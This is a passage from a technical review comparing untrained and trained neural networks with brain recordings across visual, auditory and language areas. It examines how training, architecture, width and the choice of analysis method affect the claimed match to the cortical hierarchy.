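Cichy and colleagues then correlated layer number with the strength of the match within each region. If the layers follow the sequence of areas, the match should weaken with depth in V1 and strengthen with depth in IT. In the untrained network, the match to V1 showed no significant trend with depth, and the match to IT weakened (a correlation of −0.47). In the random-label network, the match weakened almost equally in V1 (−0.40) and IT (−0.38). Its early layers matched both areas best, as in network A above.

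On this within-region test, even the scene-trained network had a significant trend only in V1, although the timing of its layers followed the expected order. A missing trend in an untrained network is therefore weak evidence against an ordering. The significant decline in IT is stronger evidence because it goes in the wrong direction.

The random-label network helps separate the effect of training itself from the effect of what the network learns. It went through the same 450,000 training steps as the object network, so its weights had moved far from their random start, but it had no consistent categories to learn. Guth and Ménard found that networks trained on random labels still learn ordinary spatial filters. If that happened here too, those filters were not enough to produce the ordering.

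Cichy and colleagues, citing Saxe and colleagues, attribute the untrained network's success in matching V1 to the tuning for oriented edges that random convolution and pooling provide. This fits the theory, which predicts that a single random stage can resemble complex cells but gives no reason to expect a match with IT. However, the result comes from a single comparison, apparently with one random draw of the weights, and researchers were still disputing in 2026 whether untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones.

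### A random network that matched IT

The poor match between the untrained network and IT seems to contradict Truzzi and Cusack, who found a random network that matched IT better than trained AlexNet did. But their random network was a variant of AlexNet developed for DeepCluster, a method that trains a network without labels by repeatedly grouping similar images and using the groups as categories. The variant uses batch normalisation and begins with fixed Sobel filters, which detect edges, remove colour and increase local contrast.

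Truzzi and Cusack measured the effect of training on both architectures and compared how well the first and last layers matched IT. With their number of participants, a *t*-value above about 2.05 is significant.

| Architecture and training | Effect of training on the match to IT | Last layer minus first, untrained | Last layer minus first, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AlexNet, with labels | Better in every layer except the first | *t* = −0.78 | *t* = 3.28 |
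| Variant, without labels | Worse in layers 1 to 4 | *t* = 1.20 | *t* = 3.49 |
| Variant, with labels | Worse in layers 2 to 5 | *t* = 1.60 | *t* = 3.61 |

In standard AlexNet, training improved the match to IT, as Cichy and colleagues also found. In the variant, training worsened the match with or without labels, so the difference in architecture matters more here than the training method. Kazemian and colleagues, and Farahat and Vinck, have tested architecture directly by varying it while leaving the weights random.

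The variant starts with edge detectors, so we cannot credit its success to random weights alone. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that these Sobel filters explain it, because in earlier work an edge detector alone matched IT much less well than AlexNet did. But edge filters followed by several random layers could still do better than edge filters alone. Testing the variant without the filters, and standard AlexNet with them, would show how much the filters contribute.

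When trained with labels, the variant also classified fewer ImageNet photographs correctly than standard AlexNet (35.9% compared with 56.6%). The damage done by training may therefore be limited to networks that learn weaker features.

The last two columns of the table cover ordering only in part, because Truzzi and Cusack analysed only IT. The last layer matched IT better than the first in all three trained networks, but the difference was not significant in any of the untrained ones. The random variant could therefore predict IT well without showing the expected rise across layers.

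The rise also had different causes in the two networks. Training improved the last layer's match to the late area in standard AlexNet, whereas in the variant it worsened the first layer's match and left the last layer's about the same. A steeper slope after training can therefore occur because early layers resemble a late area less, even if late layers don't resemble it more.

### What "57% more" means

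Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures with between 8 and 201 layers on fMRI recordings of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places. For the untrained versions, they drew random weights from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained weights in each layer. This control keeps the scale of the learned weights but not their exact distribution, so it lies between fresh starting weights and permuted trained weights.

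The group used RSA both with and without fitting the networks to the brain data. To fit a layer, they found the 100 combinations of units that varied most across 3,020 natural photographs. They weighted these combinations to match the layer's dissimilarities as closely as possible to those in IT, then weighted the layers in the same way. They tested the result on people and images not used in the fit. The comparison without fitting still weighted whole layers, but not the features within them.

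Storrs and colleagues report that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in IT, meaning the variance that remains after allowing for noise. This is a relative increase, from 12% to 19%:

| Share of explainable variance in IT | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features not fitted | 12% | 19% |
| Features fitted | 21% | 48% |

Training added 7 percentage points without fitting and 27 with it. Fitting alone helped slightly more than training alone. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives networks useful features for predicting IT but in the wrong proportions, which fitting can correct by reweighting them. An untrained network has fewer useful features to reweight, so the difference between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on whether the method allows reweighting.

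An untrained network could reach 12% in IT just by capturing what IT has in common with V1. In their data, dissimilarities in one person's IT had an average correlation of 0.163 with the group's average dissimilarities in V1. Squaring this and dividing by 0.16, the squared correlation the researchers used as the noise ceiling, gives 17%, though this may be somewhat high because both areas' data came from the same people in the same sessions. The group's V1 pattern, treated as a model of IT, would thus explain more of IT than the average unfitted untrained network.

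Before fitting, every layer of the untrained networks matched IT about equally well, while the match of trained networks peaked between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. Although these profiles differed clearly in shape, only five of the nine architectures had any layer in which the trained version matched IT significantly better.

Cho and Saul's formula predicts that the match to the brain stays flat across wide, dense random layers. Each layer raises the cosine between every pair of responses, but pairs that start out more similar stay more similar. If all images evoke equally strong responses, the rank order of the dissimilarities is the same in every layer, and so is their rank correlation with the brain recordings. A rise or fall in an untrained network must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as convolution, pooling or a limited number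 of units.

Storrs and colleagues located each network's best match to each cortical area as a fraction of the network's depth. Without fitting, the trained networks peaked at 0.59 for V1 and 0.56 for IT, so they showed no ordering. With fitting, the peaks moved to 0.48 and 0.70, a significant difference in the expected direction. A method that misses the ordering in a trained network could also miss it in an untrained one, which complicates the comparison between them. Their layer-by-layer comparison did not include untrained networks with fitted features, so it doesn't show whether fitting can also produce an ordering from random features.

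Storrs and colleagues found that training improved the match to V1 on average, whereas Cichy and colleagues found that the untrained network matched V1 better. Several differences between the studies could matter. Storrs and colleagues combined all layers before comparing the networks, scaled the untrained networks' weights to match trained ones, and showed isolated objects on a grey background instead of full photographs.

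### How the ordering develops during training

Measuring a network throughout training can show when the ordering appears, which comparing only the untrained and fully trained versions cannot. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The largest version has 7 billion parameters and trained for 10 million steps on 1.7 billion images.

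The brain data came from fMRI recordings of eight people, who each saw 10,000 natural scenes, and MEG recordings of four people, who saw 22,500 images. Raugel and colleagues measured prediction and ordering separately with three scores:

- The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured brain responses.
- The spatial score is the correlation between a region's distance from V1 and the layer that predicts it best.
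- The temporal score is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best predicts the MEG signal.

The table shows how each score changed. The half-time is the point in training at which the score reached half its final value.

| Score | Before training | After training | Half-time (share of training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | Negative, not significant | 0.96 | 0.7% |
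| Encoding | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Spatial | Negative, borderline (*p* = 0.05) | 0.40 | 4% |

The encoding scores are low because they are averages over many voxels; the best voxel reached 0.45 after training. The untrained network's score was a third of the trained network's, or a ninth if the scores are squared to approximate explained variance. The share of the match attributed to architecture therefore depends on which measure is used.

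The negative scores mean that late layers of the untrained network tended to best predict early responses and regions near V1. This agrees with the reversed timing that Cichy and colleagues found in a convolutional network, although the evidence here is weaker.

In a transformer, each patch of the image can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on, so receptive fields do not have to grow with depth as they do in a convolutional network. An untrained transformer therefore lacks one of the main architectural reasons to expect an ordering. But Raugel and colleagues also tested seven other vision models, including two convolutional ones, and report that the trained versions consistently scored higher on all three measures. The untrained scores varied more between models, as we would expect if they reflect differences in design.

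The half-times suggest that the ordering in time emerges first, then general predictive power, then the ordering in space. Part of this sequence results from defining half-time as the point when a score reaches half its final value. The encoding score starts at 0.03 and needs to reach only 0.045, a quarter of its total gain, whereas a score that starts below zero must make more than half of its gain. On an alternative version of the spatial score, which rose from −0.32 to 0.13, reaching half the final value would take 86% of the gain. The spatial score's delay relative to the encoding score may therefore be partly an artefact. The temporal score's lead is harder to explain this way, because that score also started below zero and still reached half its final value first.

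Individual regions followed a similar sequence. The last layer's encoding score reached half its final value early in training for V1 and V2, and much later for the prefrontal cortex. Across the 15 regions, the time to reach half the final score had a correlation of 0.91 with distance from V1. The network needs relatively little training to match early visual areas, which is consistent with the strong V1 result for an untrained network.

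To test the effect of the training images, the group trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter version, each on 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training raised all three scores in every case, and everyday photographs raised them most. Cichy and colleagues had concluded that the ordering required training on real-world categories. But DINOv3 was trained without category labels, so the ordering doesn't always require them, and even training on images without everyday objects improved it. The random-label network may have failed more because its task was unlearnable than because it lacked meaningful categories.

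Network size made less difference than training. Increasing the network from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the final encoding score by 0.011, from 0.096 to 0.107, while training the largest network raised it by 0.06. The larger versions gained most in higher-level regions such as the prefrontal cortex and least in V1 and V2.

### Random layers and the auditory cortex

In hearing, an untrained network's layers did appear to match cortical areas in the right order. Millet and King (2021), in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, used fMRI recordings of 102 Dutch speakers, who each listened to 60 unrelated sentences. Their network had three convolutional layers, a recurrent layer (which carries information from one moment to the next) and a fully connected output layer. They trained some copies to transcribe Dutch, English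 or Bengali and others to classify everyday sounds, and left the rest untrained. Each condition had six random initialisations, so the result does not depend on a single one.

Millet and King did not look for the best layer in each area. They began with a simple description of the sound's energy at different frequencies, fitted an encoding model to it, and then added the network's layers one after another. The contribution of layer *L* was the gain in the correlation with brain activity:

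$$\Delta R_L = R(X_0,\dots,X_L) - R(X_0,\dots,X_{L-1})$$

Here $X_0$ is the description of the sound and $X_L$ is the activity of layer *L*. In the random network, the first layers added most to predictions around the primary and secondary auditory areas and in the neighbouring superior temporal gyrus. The deepest layers added to predictions across a wider set of areas. Millet and King conclude that the layers of a random network map onto the auditory hierarchy.

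Training on Dutch raised the score of every layer except the first, which matched the brain about as well without training, much as untrained vision networks match V1. Networks trained on everyday sounds predicted primary and secondary auditory areas better than those trained on Dutch, but Dutch training gave better predictions at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, which is involved in later stages of speech processing. The trained networks were not very good at their tasks (the Dutch version had a word error rate of 59%), so better training might widen the gap between the trained and untrained networks.

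*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues) tested the ordering by comparing 19 trained networks, nine publicly available and ten of the researchers' own, with two sets of fMRI recordings covering 28 people in all. The stimuli were 165 two-second natural sounds. In most of the trained networks, middle stages best predicted the primary auditory cortex and deep stages best predicted the areas around it. The pattern appeared in both sets of recordings and with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For their control, the researchers permuted the trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

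An ordering by gain and an ordering by best stage can disagree even for the same network. In this hypothetical example, the scores are correlations with brain activity:

| | Primary area | Later area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the sound | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Layer 1 alone | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2 alone | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Gain from adding layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gain from adding layer 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

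Layer 2 is the best match for both the primary area and the later one, so the best-stage method shows no ordering. The gain method does show an ordering, because layer 1 adds most in the primary area and layer 2 adds most in the later area. Early layers enter the model first, so everything they share with later layers counts toward their gain. Millet and King's result is therefore compatible with a random network that would fail the best-stage test.

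The sounds could also contribute to a difference between the studies. Tuckute and colleagues reduced the brain's response to each two-second sound to a single number per voxel. Millet and King predicted activity over the course of whole sentences, where layers that combine information over longer periods may have an advantage. Applying the receptive-field formula to their network's settings shows that the three convolutional layers cover about 120, 320 and 520 milliseconds of sound, while the recurrent layer can draw on the entire recording. These differences exist before training and could help late layers predict activity in areas that respond to longer stretches of speech.

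The deep layers could also improve prediction merely by tracking elapsed time. The state of a random recurrent layer changes as a sentence goes on, so it may carry information about how much time has passed. If brain activity drifts over the same period, the layer will help predict it even if the two process speech in completely different ways. The description of the sound controls for volume at each moment, but not for elapsed time. Adding elapsed time to the baseline would show whether the deep layers still contribute.

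Finally, permuted weights keep their learned distribution, unlike fresh random ones, and this difference can affect how signals change with depth. Two groups could therefore reach different conclusions about "untrained" layers even if they used the same sounds and measure. Applying both analyses to both controls, using one set of recordings, would separate these explanations.

### Sentence length and position in language models

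Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings of brain responses to language. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer transformer trained to predict the next word, predicted the responses best, but untrained models also did surprisingly well. This led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes a model's computations more like the brain's.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings, focusing on fMRI data from people reading short passages. They predicted each voxel's response from only the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage. In both experiments in the data set, these two features predicted responses better on average than any combination of features that included an untrained GPT2-XL. Adding the untrained network significantly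 improved the prediction for fewer than 2% of voxels, and for none after correction for the number of tests.

An untrained transformer encodes both sentence length and position. Length comes from its nonlinearity (GELU, a smooth relative of rectification), which turns inputs with a mean of zero into outputs with a positive mean, about 0.28 for Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers summed the activity over all the words in a sentence, so this mean contributes about 2.8 to the total for ten words and 5.6 for twenty. Position comes from a set of numbers that the model adds to each word according to its place in the text. Even when these numbers are random, sentences in the same place receive the same ones.

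The untrained network's best layers do not suggest a hierarchy either. Feghhi and colleagues tested ten random initialisations. In one experiment, nine of the ten had their best layer at the input or one layer after it. In the other, nine had it one or two layers after the input. Most of the useful information was available in these early layers, and dozens of further random layers added nothing.

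How researchers split the data can even reverse a trained model's layer profile. Earlier analyses assigned sentences at random to fitting and test sets, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences have similar responses whatever they mean. With this random split, the early and late layers of trained GPT2-XL scored best, but the middle layers did when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage in a single set. Across layers, the scores from the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

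Sentence length, sentence position and fixed representations of individual words accounted for most of what trained GPT2-XL predicted when passages were kept together. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but that neither how unexpected each word was nor how many dimensions a layer's activity occupied reproduced the pattern of scores across layers.

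## Experiments that vary the architecture and leave the weights random

Testing an untrained network shows what its architecture contributes as a whole, but not which part is responsible. Several groups have therefore kept the weights random and varied the architecture. They found that rectification, pooling and local filters all matter. A random network with all three can predict V1 responses almost as well as a trained one. In later visual areas, trained networks usually predict responses clearly better, although adding many more random units seems to narrow the gap.

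An early result from mice suggested that training does not help everywhere. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition*, from Matthias Bethge's laboratory, used a convolutional network to predict responses to natural images in four areas of the mouse visual cortex. The same network with random weights predicted them equally well. Comparisons with the network's layers also gave no evidence of an order among the areas. Results in primates are more mixed, and the details of the architecture matter more.

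### What "untrained" means when researchers fit a regression

In most of these experiments, "untrained" describes the network but not the whole model. The network's weights stay random, but the researchers still fit an encoding model to its outputs, often by ridge regression, which penalises large regression weights. Without a constant term, its prediction for a new image *x* is a sum over the *n* images used for fitting:

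$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $k(x,x_i)$ is the product of each unit's responses to images $x$ and $x_i$, averaged over all units. *K* is the table of these values for every pair of images used in the fit, *y* contains the measured brain responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network affects the prediction only through *k*, which measures how similarly it responds to two images.

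Each random unit gives one noisy sample of this similarity. With *p* independent units, the error in *k* shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, so a hundred times as many units cut it to a tenth. A wider network therefore tends to predict new images better, even though its units have learned nothing. Once the error in *k* is small, adding width improves prediction very little. The score then depends on whether images that produce similar responses in the network also produce similar responses in the brain.

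A wider network also gives the regression more weights to adjust. If the network has at least as many independent outputs as there are images, a regression without a penalty can reproduce every measured response, including the noise. Testing on new images prevents this memorisation from raising the score, but the regression still benefits from having more features to choose from.

Adding random filters to a layer improves its best match to an ideal filter much faster if the filters are small. Suppose a neuron's ideal filter is 3 by 3 pixels in a greyscale image, so it has nine weights. The best match among 100 random filters typically has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with it, and the best among 10,000 has 0.92. For an 11 by 11 filter, which has 121 weights, the similarities are only 0.21 and 0.33. A fully connected unit has a weight for every pixel, so its best random match is even worse.

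### Widening three kinds of network

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared architectures at increasing widths in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built dozens of untrained networks, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. For each architecture, they increased the number of random features in the last layer by orders of magnitude. They then fitted linear maps from these features to recordings from single neurons in macaque V4 and IT, and to human fMRI responses from early, middle and high-level parts of the ventral visual stream.

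In the convolutional networks, pooling reduced the number of positions from layer to layer, while the number of channels rose. For example, going from 100 by 100 positions with 3 channels to 10 by 10 positions with 3,000 channels leaves a hundredth of the positions but ten times as many outputs. Each remaining position covers a larger patch of the image and has a thousand times as many channels to represent it.

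Fully connected networks and transformers improved somewhat with width, but convolutional networks improved far more and stayed well ahead even when all three had the same number of features. This comparison is the most informative in the study because every network had a fitted regression and the same width, so neither can explain the convolutional networks' advantage.

In human early visual cortex, the best untrained convolutional networks came close to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but in higher ventral areas they reached about 70% of its score. If that score is a correlation, they explained only about half as much of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). In macaque IT, some of them rivalled AlexNet. ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback from other areas probably matter more in high-level human cortex. The gap between the species may also come from the recording method, since fMRI differs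 from single-neuron recording.

None of these figures isolates the effect of training, because AlexNet and the widened networks also differ in architecture. A very wide random network may match a narrower trained one because its extra width compensates for its lack of training. Training the widened networks would show how much learning could still add.

### Breaking the convolutional network

Kazemian and colleagues then removed parts of the convolutional design while keeping the number of parameters similar. Without rectification, the scores dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped. Width stops helping, at least if the pooling takes averages, because every output is then a weighted sum of pixels. There can be no more independent weighted sums than there are pixels, so past that point additional channels add no new information to the regression.

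In another test they shuffled the pixels of the images, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a patch of neighbouring pixels. The scores fell again, and width helped less. Shuffling every image in the same way would not affect a random fully connected network of the kind Cho and Saul analysed, because its *k* depends only on the strengths of the two images and the angle between them, and the shuffle changes neither. The convolutional network's drop therefore reflects its use of local structure, such as edges that continue from one pixel to the next.

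Most of the predictive power remained when principal component analysis reduced the random units' outputs to a much smaller number of components. The regression therefore does not need a separate weight for every unit, which makes it hard to attribute the high scores to too many fitted weights. The network still needs its width to compute the components well, because each one combines the outputs of many random units.

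The best untrained network predicted brain responses well, but a linear classifier on its features performed far worse than AlexNet on Places365, a collection of labelled photographs of places. Random features can therefore predict brain responses well in a regression and still lack much of the category information that training supplies.

Bonner argues that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, no change of architecture alone could produce brain-like systems. The results count against the view that a good match always requires training, but training may still be crucial in high-level human areas, where the random-weight networks fall about 30% short of AlexNet's score. On the separate issue of the amount of training, EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that larger scale brings networks closer to primate behaviour, while their match to neural data levels off. In *Structure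 as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (2025), a commentary on the Kazemian study, Wang and Ponce write more cautiously than Bonner that structure alone can help explain the alignment.

### Random weights in V1 and in later areas

Farahat (2025), in *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*, reports experiments with Martin Vinck that separate early from late visual areas more sharply. They began with two versions of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, one trained on ImageNet and one with random weights. The brain data came from 166 neurons in macaque V1, 168 sites in macaque IT and fMRI of eight people. They fitted the readout, the regression from network to brain, on 80% of the images and scored it by the median correlation on the rest.

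| Area | Trained minus random (correlation) |
| --- | --- |
| Macaque V1 | 0.009 |
| Human V1, ventral part | 0.008 |
| Human V1, dorsal part | 0.012 |
| Macaque IT | 0.132 |
| Human VO1 | 0.138 |
| Human VO2 | 0.176 |

In VO1 and VO2, later areas on the underside of the occipital lobe, the benefit of training was more than ten times as large as in V1. Three other architectures gave a similar result.

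When Farahat and Vinck tracked VGG16 through training, its V1 score dropped notably after the first pass through the images and recovered only once training had converged, while its IT score rose for most of training. Training seems to have disrupted the features that first predicted V1 and later produced others that predicted it about as well, so near-equal V1 scores before and after training do not show that the features stayed the same.

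Trained and random networks may also tie in V1 because both miss some of what V1 neurons compute. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) likewise found that ordinary supervised training improved V1 prediction only modestly over random weights, and that handcrafted filters tuned for orientation and stripe width did substantially better than the learned networks.

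### Changing the nonlinearity and the pooling

To find which parts of the architecture were responsible, Farahat and Vinck built small networks with two or four convolutional layers. They chose filter sizes that gave receptive fields either 28 or 52 pixels wide at each depth, so that the effects of depth and field size could be separated. Each network used average or max pooling, and each convolution was followed by rectification, ELU (a smoother version that lets some negative values through), tanh or no nonlinearity.

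They then compared two ways of fitting each network. In one, they fitted both the filters and the readout to the brain recordings. In the other, they froze the filters at random values and fitted only the readout. "Trained" filters here are therefore filters fitted to brain responses, whereas VGG16's were trained on object labels.

| | V1, average pooling | V1, max pooling | Later areas, average pooling | Later areas, max pooling |
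| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted minus random filters, with rectification | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.214 | 0.196 |

Among the random networks, those with rectification did best in both early and late areas. Max pooling, which is also nonlinear because it takes the largest value in a neighbourhood rather than a weighted sum, helped most in networks without rectification. The readout performed poorly on random networks that had neither. Fitting the filters removed most of these differences. Across the nonlinear networks, the spread in V1 scores fell from 0.106 with random filters to 0.009 with fitted ones. Researchers who compare only trained networks could conclude that the choice of nonlinearity hardly matters.

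With fitted filters, two-layer networks predicted V1 about as well as four-layer networks, but the four-layer networks did better in the later areas IT, VO1 and VO2. The receptive fields had the same widths at both depths, so their size cannot explain the gain.

The readout in these experiments was also fairly rigid, so the V1 result does not depend on an extremely flexible regression. The final layer of the two-layer network with the smaller field has 256 channels on a 26 by 26 grid, or 173,056 outputs. Farahat and Vinck calculated the weight for each output by multiplying a channel weight, a row weight and a column weight, which required only 308 fitted numbers per neuron.

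### Complexity as an explanation

Farahat and Vinck propose that random networks predict V1 well if the functions they compute are complex enough. To measure complexity, they fed a network inputs along a straight line between two extreme images, in which every value is either −1 or 1, and recorded how each neuron's predicted response changed. They used 100 such lines with 50 points on each.

They then described each response curve as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials. These are standard curves $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on, with more turns at higher orders. If $c_k$ is the amount of the curve of order *k*, the complexity is the average order, weighted by these amounts:

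$$\text{complexity}=\frac{\sum_k k\,c_k}{\sum_k c_k}$$

The line *y* = *x* consists of $T_1$ alone, so its complexity is 1. The curve *y* = *x*³ equals three quarters of $T_1$ plus one quarter of $T_3$, which gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. (If some amounts are negative, the formula needs their sizes without the signs, because they could otherwise cancel.)

A curve relating the networks' median complexity to their scores explained 86% of the variation in scores for macaque V1 and 81% and 84% for the two parts of human V1, compared with 63%, 57% and 55% for IT, VO1 and VO2. In these later areas, random and fitted networks of similar complexity could have very different scores. Shuffling the fitted filters' weights and refitting the readout also lowered scores more there than in V1. Farahat concludes that complexity is enough for V1, whereas later areas require the precise arrangement of weights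 produced by training.

The measure supports a weaker version of this conclusion. Each curve is based on only 16 designs (four functions, two kinds of pooling, and random or fitted filters), with five random starts per design. The complexity of a predicted neuron also depends on the readout, which the researchers fitted to brain data, and not on the random network alone. The lines also run through images that look like noise, where a function may bend quite differently than it does among photographs.

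In a second experiment, Farahat and Vinck found that the pattern depended on the task. They filled handwritten digits with patches of texture and trained networks to name either the texture or the digit. Random filters with rectification did almost as well as trained ones on textures but much worse on digits. Complexity explained 95% of the variation in texture accuracy and 32% of the variation in digit accuracy. Part of this difference may come from the classifier, which received each channel's average over all positions. Averaging preserves a texture's statistics but discards the positions of a digit's strokes, so the filters have to capture the shape.

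### Orientation tuning without better prediction

To test selectivity as well as prediction, Farahat and Vinck showed their networks small striped patches at different orientations and computed each unit's circular variance,

$$CV = 1-\frac{\left|\sum_k r_k e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the response to orientation $\theta_k$. A unit that responds equally to all orientations has a value of 1, and one that responds to a single orientation has a value of 0. They compared the distribution of these values with that of 339 neurons recorded in awake macaques.

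Among the random networks, those with rectification were again the most selective and the most similar to the neurons. But fitting the filters to V1 recordings increased orientation selectivity in every nonlinear network, even where it improved the prediction score only slightly. Fitting also brought the distribution of selectivity closer to that of the neurons.

The nonlinear networks with fitted filters predicted V1 about equally well, but their distance from the neurons' distribution ranged from 0.06 for rectification with max pooling to 0.30 for tanh with max pooling. Across all networks, fitted and random, those with tuning closer to the neurons' tended to predict V1 better (the rank correlation between distance and score was −0.87). Networks that predict equally well can still differ in selectivity, so the two forms of the hierarchy claim need separate controls.

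### Searching for architectures with high scores

Researchers can also let a search choose the architecture. Kuhn, Saba-Sadiya and Roig (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, began with a population of random stacks of convolution and max-pooling layers. For each stack they drew ten sets of random weights, fitted a ridge regression from the last layer to fMRI recordings and averaged the correlations on held-out images. They discarded the worse half of the population, then made new architectures by altering the rest and splicing pairs together. After 100 generations they had one architecture each for V2, V4 and IT, with five, six and nine layers respectively.

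The table gives some of their results as percentages of the noise ceiling. EvoIT is the architecture the search found for IT.

| Network | Weights | Regression: V2 / V4 / IT | RSA: V2 / V4 / IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Random | 8.00 / 5.14 / 1.29 | 5.15 / 3.09 / 0.40 |
| AlexNet | Trained | 4.60 / 2.59 / 1.12 | 14.51 / 7.54 / 1.16 |
| VGG16 | Trained | 13.76 / 4.82 / 0.75 | 16.12 / 6.91 / 0.85 |
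| EvoIT | Random | 10.64 / 6.63 / 1.92 | 3.90 / 2.70 / 0.43 |
| EvoIT | Trained | 8.82 / 4.06 / 1.04 | 16.33 / 8.27 / 1.18 |

In Kuhn and colleagues' results, the random networks surpass pretrained classifiers only on regression in V4 and IT, although the abstract says they do so on both regression and RSA. All the trained standard networks scored higher on RSA than any random one, and in V2 the trained VGG16 also scored highest on regression. Across the six architectures tested, training raised the RSA score in all 18 combinations of architecture and area but lowered the regression score in 16 of them. The group suggests that the search may have favoured regression because it used regression to select the survivors.

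The trained networks were also weak baselines, because Kuhn and colleagues trained them only on CIFAR-10, for seven passes through its small photographs. A random network that outperforms them might not outperform one trained on ImageNet. In IT, no network reached 2% of the noise ceiling, so the ranking there rests on very small differences.

EvoIT contained a part almost identical to the architecture for V4, which in turn contained a part almost identical to the architecture for V2. The group, whose main interest was the brain's hierarchy, takes this as evidence that the brain needs the earlier representations to compute the later ones. However, the search rules favoured a pattern like this. They required the number of filters to increase with depth, and after the first two generations the search scored only the last layer, which placed the match to IT at the end.

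### When a search becomes a form of fitting

Selection on brain data shaped EvoIT's architecture, although gradients never changed its weights. Each generation kept the designs that best predicted the recordings, so the choice of layers, filter sizes and strides carries information about those recordings. Such a network can show that an architecture with random weights can predict a brain area, but it cannot serve as a baseline free of fitting to data.

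Selection also inflates scores. Suppose 1,000 architectures were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best of them would appear about 0.65 points better than it was, which is roughly EvoIT's lead over a random AlexNet in IT. Averaging over ten sets of weights reduces the error from the choice of weights, but not the error from the choice of images. Kuhn and colleagues describe only one held-out set, which they used to choose the survivors. Three separate searches ended with almost the same architecture, which is reassuring about the search procedure, but all three used the same five people and the same 872 images. Testing the selected architecture on new images and new people would give a less biased score.

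Hand-designed networks also have this problem to some extent. Engineers kept AlexNet's combination of rectification, pooling and local filters because it worked on photographs, so even an untrained AlexNet benefits from earlier experience with natural images. Picking the best of dozens of random designs by their brain scores is also a small search. Tripp (2018), in *Optimizing deep convolutional network architectures to match visual cortex*, proposed instead choosing network settings that match anatomical and physiological data, such as the size of receptive fields in each area and the share of inputs the area receives from each source. If a network built this way predicted responses well, the prediction would test the design, because brain scores had not been used to choose it.

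### A starting point or a rich random basis

Researchers who emphasize architecture interpret these results as evidence that convolution, pooling and rectification make a network similar to the visual cortex before training, and that experience then refines it. Bonner expects that a better starting design could make learning much faster. ScienceBlog relates the idea to development, in which the brain might start with a surplus of features, then prune and refine them. In earlier work from the same laboratory, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) had argued in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* that the spatial filters of such models do not need to be learned.

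This reading is open to doubt even if every score is correct. A large collection of random nonlinear features can approximate many different functions, and fitting the readout selects the combination that suits each neuron or voxel. The resemblance to the brain may therefore come from the fitted combination. Farahat cautions that regression scores can depend on the number of features, both in itself and relative to the number of images. Convolution also resembles the cortex only loosely. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls shared weights and feature maps crude approximations of cortical organisation.

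The sceptical account explains why width helps, but not why it helps convolutional networks so much more than others with equally many features. That difference has to come from the architecture. The difference is weaker evidence that the untrained networks start out close to the brain, because convolutional networks may only have a more useful basis for describing natural images. Farahat raises the possibility that V1 is itself a large set of nonlinear, partly random features from which later areas select what they need, which would blur the line between the two readings. Kazemian and colleagues do not claim that the cortex works as a bank of random features.

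Width also makes it harder to test whether successive layers of such networks match successive areas. Kazemian and colleagues widened the last layer and used it to predict both early and late areas, so their results do not show whether this ordering holds. If the last layer has many times more features than the others, it may predict every area best for that reason alone. A fair test would give the regression the same number of features from each layer.

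## Reanalyses: how the measure of similarity changes the result

The studies that disagree about whether training improves the match to V1 used different networks, images and participants, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis. Four 2026 preprints by Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, come closer to showing this because they analyse the same small network in many ways. In the first, the untrained network matched V1 better. In the last, Leutenegger traced that advantage to the choice of normalisation for the fMRI data.

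### An untrained network ahead at V1

For *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (April 2026), Leutenegger trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The brain data came from THINGS, a public collection of object photographs and fMRI recordings. Three people had each seen the same 720 photographs once.

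The comparison used RSA with correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two response patterns. This distance is 0 for patterns with the same shape and 2 for opposite ones. Each network pattern consisted of the average responses of the 32 channels in the first convolutional layer (Conv1), taken over all positions.

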